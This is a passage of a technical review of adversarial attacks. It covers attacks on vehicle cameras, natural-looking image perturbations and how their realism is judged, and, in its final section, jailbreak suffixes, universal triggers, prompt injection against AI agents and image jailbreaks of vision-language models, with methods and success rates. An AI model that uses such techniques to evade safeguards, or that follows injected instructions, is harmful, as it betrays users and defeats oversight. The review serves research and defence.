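Testing for such effects requires a *closed loop*, in which the model's output moves the vehicle and so changes what the camera films next. Nguyen and colleagues ran closed-loop tests on two small research vehicles, a JetRacer and a Yahboom ROSMaster X3, at 1 to 2 metres per second. A network uses the lower half of each camera frame to predict a point on the road ahead, and a simple controller steers towards it. Each run lasted 13 seconds, with the attack active for the last eight.

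They compared five kinds of attack:

- FGSM, computed on each frame inside the car's software, changed the steering moderately and hardly slowed the computer.
- PGD, inserted at the same point, changed the steering substantially and also slowed the processing of frames, because the car's own computer had to run the attack's repeated steps.
- Tampering with data on its way through the software changed the steering strongly when it replaced the network's output, at almost no computing cost.
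- Delaying or dropping frames, or flooding the system with traffic, made the vehicle respond late but usually changed the steering little.
- A projector that threw false lane lines onto the track changed the steering strongly and did not slow the computer.

The FGSM and PGD results are little evidence of what an outside attacker could do, because Nguyen and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already broken into the vehicle and had the model's weights. An attacker with that access can overwrite the steering command directly, which had a strong and steady effect without any adversarial example. Only the projected lines were applied from outside the vehicle. Like Shuvo and Hossain's road paintings, they may not count as adversarial examples, since a person would see lane lines too.

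The vehicles were also easier to fool than a commercial car should be, because they had one camera, no other sensors to check it against, and no defences, and they drove on clearly marked tracks in controlled light. The experiment shows that a model's wrong outputs can affect how a vehicle drives when nothing corrects them first. A commercial system has more stages that could correct them.

Many studies of new attacks still test only the detector. Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the CARLA simulator to place their patches on the sides and rear of trucks, then ran a detector on still images taken from several viewpoints. They did not test whether a simulated car would brake or steer differently.

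### A wrapped car and a Flock camera

In August 2026 Bill Swearingen, a security researcher who runs a project called noRecognition, publicly tested an adversarial pattern on a live Flock Safety camera at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. He covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in the computer-generated pattern and drove it past the camera. Flock Safety's cameras photograph passing vehicles, and police departments across the United States use them to check number plates and search for cars.

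*An "invisible" car?* (Cluley, 2026) reports that a camera filmed a car in a printed wrap, but the detection software did not log it. The wheels presented a difficulty. The wrap did not cover the number plate, and a person watching the footage would still see a car. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* explains that a car the software does not mark as a vehicle has no entry in the database, so nobody can later look it up or link it to other sightings.

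The evidence in August came from one drive-by demonstration that Swearingen ran himself at one camera. Centrum.cz notes that no independent audit, raw logs or complete video had appeared. One car that a camera failed to log is weak evidence, because these cameras can also fail without an attack. Hackers took one down and copied its data. The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026), which relays an analysis by WIRED and 404 Media, reports about 27,000 storage errors in that camera's logs, along with crashes and reboots.

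The project has published more figures for its digital tests, and Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* summarises them. Swearingen's system generated patterns, tested them against eleven detection models and changed them whenever a model detected the object, over 31.7 million trials. The tests simulated printing and filming, and the attacker had full access to the models' weights. On a detector taken from a real camera, the best result was 148 misses in 240 cases, or 61.7%. Cluley reports Swearingen's claim that the system beats all eleven models, but the project has not shown any single pattern that does so.

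Unlike the attacks on the four cars, this one was probably not a blind transfer. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026), a personal blog post, says that Swearingen had examined the model file from Flock's own cameras. If so, the demonstration shows what someone with white-box access to the detector can do. The post also reports that Swearingen was selling clothing with such patterns and had raised $194,103 on Kickstarter by 4 September, which is another reason to want independent measurements.

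A September video by the car channel Donut Media gave more detail and less favourable results. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera identified the bare Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen says the camera saves a photograph only at 75% or above, so a wrap has to bring the confidence below that. When only the bodywork was wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. It is unclear whether the car at DEF CON also had covered windows.

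No published account describes a test with plain vinyl over the same surfaces. Without one, the effect of the computed pattern cannot be separated from the effect of hiding windows that may help a detector recognise a car. Zhu and colleagues included such controls for their patches. On one image collection, their computed patch reduced the detectors' average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, to 28.3%, while a plain white patch left it at 50.5%.

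Other untested conditions include night, rain, different speeds and angles, and other Flock cameras. The number of photographs also matters, as it does with signs. The Blaze reports that the camera takes roughly 28 to 100 when something moves into view. If the software checked 28 photographs independently and logged the car after a single detection, a car with a wrap that worked 95% of the time on each photograph would go unlogged only about 24% of the time. The photographs are not independent, and nobody outside Flock has published how the software combines them, so the true figure could be much higher.

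Neither Cluley nor Carscoops quotes a reply from Flock about the wrap. In September, the company responded to the report on the dismantled camera, saying that removing or tampering with its cameras is illegal and that the hackers had not reported their findings under its policy for security researchers.

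## Natural-looking attacks and how naturalness is judged

Bill Swearingen's wrapped Yaris may have evaded a Flock camera's software, but passers-by would have noticed it. Other attackers need to alter an object so that it fools the model without making people suspicious. Researchers call such attacks imperceptible, stealthy, natural or unrestricted, and often use these terms interchangeably, although an attack can have one of these qualities without the others.

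### Four different notions

An *imperceptible* change goes unnoticed, while an *inconspicuous* (or natural-looking) one, such as grime on a stop sign, is visible but seems ordinary.

An *unrestricted* adversarial example does not have to resemble any particular original. A new stop sign that an attacker makes in an unusual typeface qualifies if drivers still read "stop" and the classifier does not. A purple stop sign can qualify in the same way, although drivers would find it very odd. A classifier may also misread a genuine sign in low sun without anyone trying to cause the error.

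Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, put the difference between ordinary and unrestricted examples into symbols. Let o(x) be the label that people give an image, f(x) the model's label, O the set of images that people can label, and T a set of test images. The ordinary, perturbation-based examples are

$$A_p=\{x\in O:\ \exists\,x'\in T,\ \lVert x-x'\rVert\le\varepsilon,\ f(x')=o(x')=o(x)\ne f(x)\}$$

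and the unrestricted ones are

$$A_u=\{x\in O:\ o(x)\ne f(x)\}$$

The second set contains all of the first. It also includes any ordinary photograph that the model misclassifies, because its definition does not require an attacker.

ImageNet-A is a collection of such photographs. According to *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), the dataset's makers downloaded pictures from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, then deleted every picture for which a ResNet-50 network either predicted the correct class or gave it more than 15% confidence. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) reports that they also manually removed pictures with several objects. This left 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 classes.

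Low accuracy on ImageNet-A is partly a result of how its images were selected. If a network misclassifies 50 of 1,000 photographs and the filter keeps only those 50, the network's accuracy falls from 95% on the full set to 0% on the filtered set. ImageNet-A is a useful stress test, but its images are unaltered, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual, narrower sense.

### Why pixel distance is a poor guide

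Two images can look the same even when the pixel distance between them is large. If a row of alternating black and white pixels shifts by one place, every pixel changes by the full range, yet the row still looks like the same fine stripes. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives two examples of slightly shifted or rotated images that a network misclassified, a dog labelled "cat" and a horse labelled "truck". In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values changed, and the largest change was at least 87% of the range. An attack limited to changes of 8/255 per colour value could not have produced either image, and defences trained against such attacks fail on them.

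A small distance is also not sufficient for two images to look alike. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that erasing a few important edges can change what people see while barely affecting the distance. Sharif and colleagues tested this with 399 participants in the United States, in three online studies that each used a different distance measure. Because people can judge similarity in many ways, participants named what they saw instead of judging how similar two images looked. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool only a network, and a third saw images altered to fool both the network and people while staying close to the originals.

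On handwritten digits, the alterations for the third group changed about 4% of the pixels (roughly 31 of 784), comparable to earlier attacks. People then recognised the original digit only about 3% of the time. Sharif and colleagues stress that published adversarial examples may still be imperceptible, since most attackers do not try to mislead people. But the budget permits changes that do mislead people, so a defender who uses adversarial training to make a network keep its label for every change within the budget may be teaching it the wrong answer for some images.

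### Searching an image generator

An attacker can use only images that a generator can produce, instead of limiting how much the pixels change. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector z, into a complete image, so the attacker can adjust z instead of the pixels.

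Song and colleagues used a generator g(z, y) that also takes the intended class y, such as the digit 3. To make the attacked model f answer t instead, they minimised

$$-\log f\big(t\mid g(z,y)\big)+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-\varepsilon,\,0\big)-\lambda_2\log c\big(y\mid g(z,y)\big)$$

The first term falls as the attacked model becomes more confident in t. The second keeps the m latent numbers near a random starting point z⁰, so that different starts give different images. With ε = 0.1, moving a latent number from 0.50 to 0.58 adds nothing to the sum, while moving it to 0.75 adds 0.15. The third term favours images that a separate classifier c still recognises as the intended class.

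That separate classifier can also be wrong. *AT-GAN* (2019) notes that its agreement does not guarantee a realistic image, so people have to check the results. Song and colleagues showed each image to five online workers and used the majority label. Since they kept only images that the attacked model got wrong, their success rate is the share of those images that people labelled as intended.

The generated digits were first tested on two classifiers with mathematical guarantees. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the guarantees capped any attack's success at 35.0% and 5.8%. The generated digits succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time. The guarantees still held, because they cover only small changes to existing digits. The generator was unreliable for some classes, and people judged only 48.3% and 57.3% of its intended 1s to be 1s.

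The attack with generated images succeeded 84.2% to 91.1% of the time on three networks with adversarial training. PGD with a small budget reached 59.9% on one network and 20.5% on another, and the best published attack on the third reached 10.4%. The comparison understates the difference in one respect, because the generated images had to produce a chosen wrong label, while the other attacks could produce any wrong label.

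The attacks transferred poorly, however. Song and colleagues tested the valid digits that fooled Mądry and colleagues' robust network on a network with the same design but ordinary training. That network classified 95.1% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% of normal digits.

Later attacks applied the same idea to more realistic generators. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) searches the latent space of StyleGAN2, which produces detailed images in a single domain such as faces or vehicles. The attack needs only the target model's outputs. In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021), Hu and colleagues searched a pretrained generator for a picture, such as an animal, that makes a person detector miss whoever carries it. A dog on a shirt attracts less attention than a square of coloured noise, but limiting the search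 to pictures the generator can produce leaves fewer options than a patch that can use any colours.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers would have full access to the defending model and could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, not just images produced by a generator. An attack would succeed if every human judge agreed on the label and the model confidently gave the other one. The model could decline to answer, but it had to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly. One confident mistake would defeat a model, and the first defence to survive 90 days would win a large prize.

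The contest uses birds and bicycles because people can label almost any picture of them with certainty. The task would be harder to define for classes that overlap, such as cups and mugs. The rules do not require pictures to look ordinary, so a model that passed would be robust to both natural-looking and bizarre attacks.

### Style transfer and diffusion models

*Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) introduces AdvCam, which combines an attack with neural style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the style of another. The attacker chooses a region of a real object and a picture of a suitable style, such as rust. AdvCam then optimises the region's texture to fool the model while still resembling that style. The texture's distance from the style replaces the pixel budget, so the colours may change a great deal.

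With AdvCam, the attacker has to choose the region and the style by hand, which makes success rates hard to compare. Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, left the method out of their measurements because it depends on one network's layers and has no clear rule for choosing the style image.

Patches on traffic signs often cover the number or arrow, where drivers look. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, place them along the sign's border instead. Their optimisation penalises differences in colour, texture and fine detail between the patch and the sign. They report success rates of up to 90%.

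Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, allow subtler changes. DiffAttack alters an existing image in the model's latent space. Instead of limiting pixel changes, it is designed to keep the model's self-attention maps, which record how parts of the picture relate to each other, close to those of the original. The layout therefore stays the same while textures and small details shift.

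In their 2026 transfer benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that this subtlety reduces success on other models. DiffAttack fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 92.3% of images, but it fooled seven other ordinary networks on an average of 45.2%. LTP, the strongest of the seven generation-based attacks, trains a generator to push the network's internal features as far as possible from their normal values. It fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images and the other seven networks on an average of 87.5%.

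The difference was smaller on the five defended systems, where DiffAttack averaged 43.6% and LTP 52.7%. DiffAttack had the highest success rate of the seven on the adversarially trained network, at 45.7%, but most of that is probably the network's ordinary error rate. It also did better than the plain momentum attack on average, though Wang and colleagues warn against comparing different types of attack. They measured only success rates, so the benchmark shows how much DiffAttack's subtlety reduces its success but not how much less noticeable its images are.

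### Shadows, fog and damage

Some attacks imitate things that happen to objects outdoors. In a shadow attack, the attacker simulates a shadow across a sign and chooses the shadow's outline and position. The change must look like blocked light, so the attacker can darken part of the sign but not add arbitrary colours.

Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, use fog in aerial photographs. They start with random, cloud-like noise C, in which every value lies between 0 and 1, and blend it into the image x:

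$$F=0.8\,C+0.2,\qquad x'=0.6\,F+0.4\,x$$

The attack then adjusts C in 20 gradient steps, smoothing it after each one. Two blending strengths replace ε, and 60% of every pixel's value comes from the fog. Under the thickest fog, a black pixel turns grey, going from 0 to 153 out of 255, a far larger change than the usual pixel budgets allow.

But the adversarial part of the change is small. Each step changes a fog value by at most 1/255, so 20 steps change it by at most 20/255, and blending reduces this to 0.6 × 0.8 × 20/255, or 9.6/255. The attacked image is therefore far from the clear photograph but within about 10/255 of the same photograph under ordinary fog. This helps explain why the fog can look natural and still fool undefended networks in 96.8% of cases on one image collection and 99.96% on another.

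Zhuang and colleagues also tested fog without the gradient steps. At the density they chose, most models kept over 90% of their usual accuracy, so the pattern in the fog causes most of the loss in accuracy. Fog computed on three networks fooled five others 83.7% of the time on one collection and 51.6% on the other. Despite the title, the attack requires editing the image file, because no one can arrange real fog over a city with such precision.

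Irshad and colleagues' attack makes traffic signs look damaged. They trained a GAN on 2,272 photographs of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones to add scratches, rust or fading to a clean sign. A list of numbers, the damage style code, controls what the damage looks like. The attacker can change each number s to any value between s − α|s| and s + α|s|, so α limits the change in place of a pixel budget. With α = 1.5, a value of 0.5 may become anything from −0.25 to 1.25. The search tries 30 codes at each of up to 15 strengths and uses the attacked model's confidence scores to choose among them.

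They measured success on eight classifiers and two collections of signs, and asked 32 people to rate how realistic the images looked from 1 to 5.

| Image | Success, first collection | Success, second collection | Mean realism rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sign | – | – | 4.17 |
| Simulated wear | 91.4% | 93.3% | 3.66 |
| Laser beam | 70.1% | 59.7% | 2.17 |
| Shadow | 81.4% | 73.5% | 1.66 |

These results suggest that attacks can look more natural without succeeding less often. But Irshad and colleagues chose α by raising it until about 98% of attacks succeeded, not by what people would accept, and the images became less similar to the clean signs as α rose. Simulated wear also succeeded far less often on classifiers that the attacker had not queried, averaging between 28% and 64% depending on the surrogate and the collection.

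The physical test used a printed image of a damaged "50" sign, photographed indoors and outdoors. Because the rust is only printed, an attacker would have to put the print over the real sign or replace the sign. Real wear can also mislead a classifier, but then the damage is random and no attacker caused the mistake.

### Automatic scores

Researchers often support claims of naturalness with automatic scores, which take less effort than asking people. Two older scores, PSNR and SSIM, compare an altered image with its original. PSNR is based on squared pixel differences, so it has the same faults as L2 distance. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images.

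LPIPS compares what a neural network computes from the two images. The network produces a list of activations at each position in each layer, and LPIPS rescales every list to length 1. An activation list of (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), and so does (6, 8), so a uniformly stronger response doesn't count as a difference. With ĝ for the rescaled activations, n for the number of positions in layer l, and w for a set of weights, the score is

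$$d(x,x')=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{p}\big\lVert w_l\odot\big(\hat g_l(x)_p-\hat g_l(x')_p\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

The weights in the LPIPS distance come from a large set of human judgements about which images look alike. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) allows the attacker any change that keeps an LPIPS distance below a chosen limit.

LPIPS relies on a neural network, however, and an attacker can fool that network too. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) looked at cases where the metrics matched human judgement about which of two images was closer to a reference, and found that imperceptible changes often reversed the metrics' ranking but not people's. *R-LPIPS* (2023) likewise finds that metrics built on deep networks inherit their sensitivity to adversarial perturbations, and tries to make LPIPS more robust with adversarial training. A low LPIPS distance is therefore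 weak evidence of similarity when the attacker has optimised the image against LPIPS, and better evidence when the attack did not use LPIPS.

Guo and colleagues also list FID among the measures of imperceptibility. It compares the features a neural network extracts from a set of generated images with those from a set of real ones, and a lower value is better. Because FID measures how realistic the images are as a group, one grotesque sign among a thousand realistic ones hardly changes it, yet an attacker may put up that sign. A low FID also doesn't show that an altered photograph resembles its original.

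### Asking people

Human judgements are better evidence of naturalness, but the questions put to people differ between studies. Song and colleagues' majority votes show only that people recognised the digit. When they checked this method on ordinary digits, 99.6% of majority votes were correct.

In a separate test, Song and colleagues paired each generated digit with a real one and asked people to pick out the fake. For digits computed against one of the guaranteed defences, people were right 76.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When PGD's budget was raised to 0.31 so that it succeeded about as often, people picked out its images 92.9% of the time. The generated digits were therefore harder to spot than heavy pixel noise, but people could still usually tell them from real ones.

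In Irshad and colleagues' study, 32 people rated ten groups of road sign images in random order, without knowing which method had made them. The raters were 23 to 35 years old, and 17 had a background in computer vision. A statistical test confirmed that the ratings differed by method, which was almost certain given how low the laser and shadow images scored. The test does not establish that simulated wear looks as real as a photograph. Shadows may also have scored low because their simulated shapes were simple, and a real shadow on a sign would presumably look more natural.

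In both studies people looked at isolated pictures, and the sign raters had no time limit. A driver sees a sign for a few seconds among traffic and has no reason to suspect it, while a maintenance worker may look at it for much longer. In a more direct test of whether an altered object is inconspicuous, it would be placed in its usual surroundings and people would be asked whether they noticed anything unusual or would report it.

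*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses people's judgements during the attack, instead of a pixel distance, to guide the search. The search takes only a few rounds, so people have a manageable number of questions to answer. Using human judgements avoids the gaps in what an automatic score measures, but the result depends on who answers and what they are asked.

### When small changes also sway people

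The definition of an adversarial example assumes that people read the image correctly and only the model gets it wrong. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues tested this in 2018 by showing people altered images for less than a tenth of a second. Perturbations computed to fool networks also misled some viewers. Sharif and colleagues note that these perturbations were larger than attacks normally use, and the brief display gave viewers little time to look again.

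Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller changes in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), as small as two levels out of 255. They showed people two altered copies of one picture, such as one of a vase, and asked which looked more like a cat. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance.

A person choosing between two vases may favour one and still call both vases. The experiment therefore does not show that such changes make people misread images, and the definition still holds. But it weakens the common assumption that a change nobody notices has no effect on human vision. It also fits the idea that some perturbations contain real traces of the target class, since random noise would not push people's choices towards that class.

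### Stripes that mislead depth estimates

Some ordinary patterns cause errors without any optimisation. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports a study led by Sara Rampazzi on stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two viewpoints. The system finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance is the focal length (in pixels) times the gap between the cameras, divided by the shift.

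Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 12 centimetres apart. A shift of 10 pixels between the two images means the object is 12 metres away. If the object is a fence with identical stripes every 5 pixels, the system may match a stripe with its neighbour, because both look the same. The shift would then be 15 pixels, which puts the fence at 8 metres, or 5 pixels, which puts it at 24 metres.

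Rampazzi's team found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as braking. A small, well-placed pattern could cause such an error. The university's account gives no success rates, so it does not show how often ordinary fences cause these errors.

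The stripes are hard to classify because whether they are an attack depends on why the fence was built. A striped fence built for ordinary reasons causes a naturally occurring error, but the same fence is an attack if someone puts it up to make cars brake. People would see an ordinary fence either way, so participants in a realism study would give both the same rating. The projected checkerboard is also an attack, but a driver behind the vehicle would probably find it strange.

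A defence that looks for signs of tampering would miss the fence in either case. Rampazzi's team instead changed how the systems handle repeated patterns. Their conventional algorithm recognises these patterns and avoids choosing a wrong match, and they modified the AI models to respond differently to them. This approach does not depend on whether anyone meant to cause the error.

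## Universal and transferable attacks on language and multimodal models

Attackers have also built universal, transferable and natural-looking attacks on language models. These attacks need a different kind of search, because an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount.

### Why gradient steps do not carry over

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the gradient with respect to these numbers, just as for pixels. But the input must consist of real tokens, and their embeddings lie far apart.

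Suppose each word's embedding has two numbers. The current word is (1, 0), and the gradient of the loss that the attacker wants to lower is (0.5, −2). A small step against the gradient gives (0.95, 0.2), which matches no word. The nearest real word is still (1, 0), so rounding undoes the step. Pixels are also limited to a fixed set of values, the whole numbers, but the next colour value is always close by.

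Attackers therefore use the gradient only to rank replacements. If they swap a word with embedding e for one with embedding e′, the straight-line approximation behind FGSM predicts that the loss changes by

$$(e'-e)\cdot\nabla_e L$$

In the example, the word (0, 1) has a predicted change in loss of −0.5 − 2 = −2.5, and the word (1, 0.5) has −1. The first looks better, but the prediction may be badly wrong because swapping a word is a large change. So the attacker computes the real loss for the most promising candidates, keeps the best one, and repeats.

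Text also has no close equivalent of the budget ε. The attacker usually limits the number of added tokens instead, and a reader can see the added tokens.

### Universal triggers

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, adapted universal image perturbations to text. A universal trigger is a short sequence of tokens that makes a model give a chosen prediction when the attacker joins it to any input from a dataset. With s for the trigger, x for an input and ỹ for the chosen prediction, the attacker solves

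$$\min_{s}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[L\big(f(s\,\Vert\,x),\,\tilde y\big)\Big]$$

where s ∥ x means the trigger followed by the input. This is the general attack formula with an average over inputs, and the allowed set S contains every token sequence of a given length.

One attack targeted a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Adding a three-word trigger to positive reviews cut the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger cut it to 46% and a ten-word trigger to 13%. Longer triggers work better but are easier to notice.

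In another task, models decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Adding one word to the second sentence reduced accuracy on the "follows" cases from about 90% to below 2% on three models, including one that Wallace and colleagues had not used to find the words. The words matched known biases in the training data, so the attack exposed a shortcut the models had learned. But some of the words were negations, which might also change how a person understands the sentence, so the film-review triggers are clearer adversarial examples.

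Transfer was less consistent in question answering, where the trigger had to make a model return an answer chosen in advance. A trigger for "who" questions worked 48.3% of the time on the model used to compute it, but only 4.2% to 21.9% of the time on three others. The trigger for "why" questions worked better on one of the other models (49.7%) than on the model used to compute it (31.6%).

### One suffix for many requests and several models

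By 2023, developers were training chatbots to refuse harmful requests. An input that makes a chatbot comply anyway is a *jailbreak*. People had mostly written jailbreaks by hand, and automatic searches for them had been unreliable. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for a single suffix, a string of tokens that an attacker could add to the end of many different requests.

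Their loss is low when the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Write rⱼ for a request, aⱼ for the opening of an answer that complies with it, and s for the suffix. The attacker minimises the total over several requests and several models f:

$$\min_{s}\;\sum_{f}\sum_{j}-\log P_f\big(a_j\mid r_j\,\Vert\,s\big)$$

Summing over requests is meant to make a suffix universal, and summing over models is meant to make it transfer to other models. Zou and colleagues first computed suffixes on one model at a time, using 25 requests, and tested them on 100 other requests. The suffixes worked on 98% of the new requests for Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, and on 84% for Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat.

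For the transfer tests, the researchers computed suffixes on two Vicuna models, or on those two plus two Guanaco models, and tried them on commercial chatbots with 388 new requests.

| Attacked model | Request alone | Suffix from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
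| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as a success if at least one of four suffixes worked on it, so it does not measure the strength of a single universal suffix. If four suffixes each worked independently on 40% of requests, at least one would work on 87%. The scoring for PaLM-2 was also lenient, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight answers per request and counted a success if any of them complied.

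As with images, success on other models rose and then declined as the search went on, even though the loss on the surrogate models kept falling or levelled off. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting to the surrogates. They also suggested that the suffixes transferred well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. If so, the surrogates were partial copies of the attacked models, and an attacker should expect less transfer to unrelated models.

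### How far the transfer held up

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, repeated the search with the same groups of surrogates and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They measured how much the suffixes raised the share of harmful answers compared with the requests alone. This comparison is needed because some models answer harmful requests without any attack.

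Some suffixes transferred to chatbots fine-tuned only on example answers, but on the six models trained with human or automated preferences between answers, the average increase in attack success rate was close to zero. Transfer was unreliable even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat. Suffixes computed directly on the 13B version raised its success rate by only 4 percentage points on average.

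Meade and colleagues used the same 25 requests for the search and the evaluation, which made the test easy for the attacker and the failures more telling. They also reran part of the 2023 experiment with its original settings and got similar results on the models that both studies covered. They conclude that the two studies disagree because theirs included a wider range of models. Both sets of figures can be right, but the earlier ones describe a group of models that were easier to attack.

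Success rates also differed widely between models in other tests. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that suffixes computed on the attacked model, one for each request, succeeded 77% of the time on a Mistral model but 5% on Llama-3-8B. In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5 in 15.5% of cases and to GPT-4 in 17.0%, more than the 9.0% they achieved on Llama-2. The study takes this as a sign of weaknesses that many models share. The suffixes may not account for all the GPT-4 successes, though, since Zou and colleagues found that an earlier version of GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of their requests without one.

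Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested newer models against *prompt injection*, which has a different goal. The attacker plants text in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The researchers computed strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, kept cases that had worked there at least once, and then tried the strings on larger models. Some strings were for one known task, while others had to work across many tasks.

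| Model | String for one task | Universal string |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, with extended reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

The strings kept some of their effect within the Qwen family but lost nearly all of it on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The universal strings did worse than the single-task ones on the surrogate but better on every other model with separate figures in the table. Averaging over tasks probably stopped the search from relying on details peculiar to Qwen3-4B. The test covered only 20 pairs of user task and attacker goal, so small differences may be due to chance.

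GPT-5 was still vulnerable to an attacker who could query it. Hofer and colleagues had one language model write injections and improve them using the attacked model's responses. The injections succeeded in under 5% of attempts on GPT-5, but when the researchers ran the whole procedure four times, the universal version succeeded at least once on 30% of the 80 task pairs. It never worked in the travel-booking setting, which they had left out of the search. Access to the attacked model therefore mattered much more than it had seemed to in 2023.

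### From nonsense to fluent text

The strings from these gradient searches are mostly gibberish. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple rules can catch them. One common measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising. For n tokens with predicted probabilities p₁ to pₙ it is

$$\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\Big)^{-1/n}$$

A text's perplexity is 10 if each token has a probability of 1/10 given the words before it, and 20,000 if each has a probability of 1/20,000, as in a jumble of unrelated fragments. A filter can reject the jumble based on perplexity alone, but fluent adversarial text has a perplexity similar to that of ordinary writing.

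Researchers therefore began to look for triggers that read like normal language, just as others had replaced coloured noise on a shirt with a picture of a dog. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced triggers that looked natural to people but still changed classifiers' predictions. Later methods for attacking chatbots start with readable text and alter its sentences and paragraphs.

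Meade and colleagues also tested AutoDAN, which generates fluent prompts. Its attacks transferred as inconsistently as the gibberish strings, and they did particularly poorly on the preference-trained models.

Fluent attacks can outperform gradient-based ones even when the attacker has white-box access to the model. In Hofer and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, injections written by a language model succeeded about 45% of the time, compared with 23% to 24% for gradient-based strings, even though the method that wrote them used only the target model's outputs. On the two groups of tasks where they compared the two versions, the gradient-based search succeeded about 33% of the time when it chose replacement tokens at random and 25% when it used the gradient. The gradient was thus little help in this setting, and full white-box access gave less of an advantage than it does with images.

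Fluent text can still be conspicuous. Many of the successful injections were coherent commands that a person opening the email would find strange, more like a bright patch on a road sign than simulated rust. But an agent may read the email when no person does, and then the attack only has to get past automatic filters.

### Images that transfer between vision-language models

A vision-language model usually has a vision encoder, a language model, and a small network that passes the encoder's output to the language model. An attacker can try to jailbreak such a model with an image. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks on more than 40 open models by adjusting the pixels of one image so that the model would give harmful answers to many different written requests.

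The adversarial images always jailbroke the models used to compute them, and they were universal because they also worked on new requests. They had little or no effect on other models, even ones with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Computing an image on eight models at once took about as many steps as computing it on one, and the image jailbroke all eight but no models outside the group.

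Schaeffer and colleagues found that attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. They tested four models that had started from identical weights, three of which had received extra training data. An image computed on the first model raised its harmfulness score to about 87.5% and raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Transfer between versions of one model weakened as training continued. An image computed on eight close relatives of the attacked model worked almost as well as a direct attack. It never worked on a relative whose connecting network had first been trained separately, even though the starting weights were the same.

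They suggested that an image gives the attacker so many options that the search can find a solution specific to whichever surrogate models are used. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 allows about 10¹⁰⁴ possibilities, while their images of 512 by 512 pixels allowed about 10 to the power of 1.9 million. The number of options cannot be the whole explanation, because attacks on image classifiers also search enormous numbers of images and often transfer.

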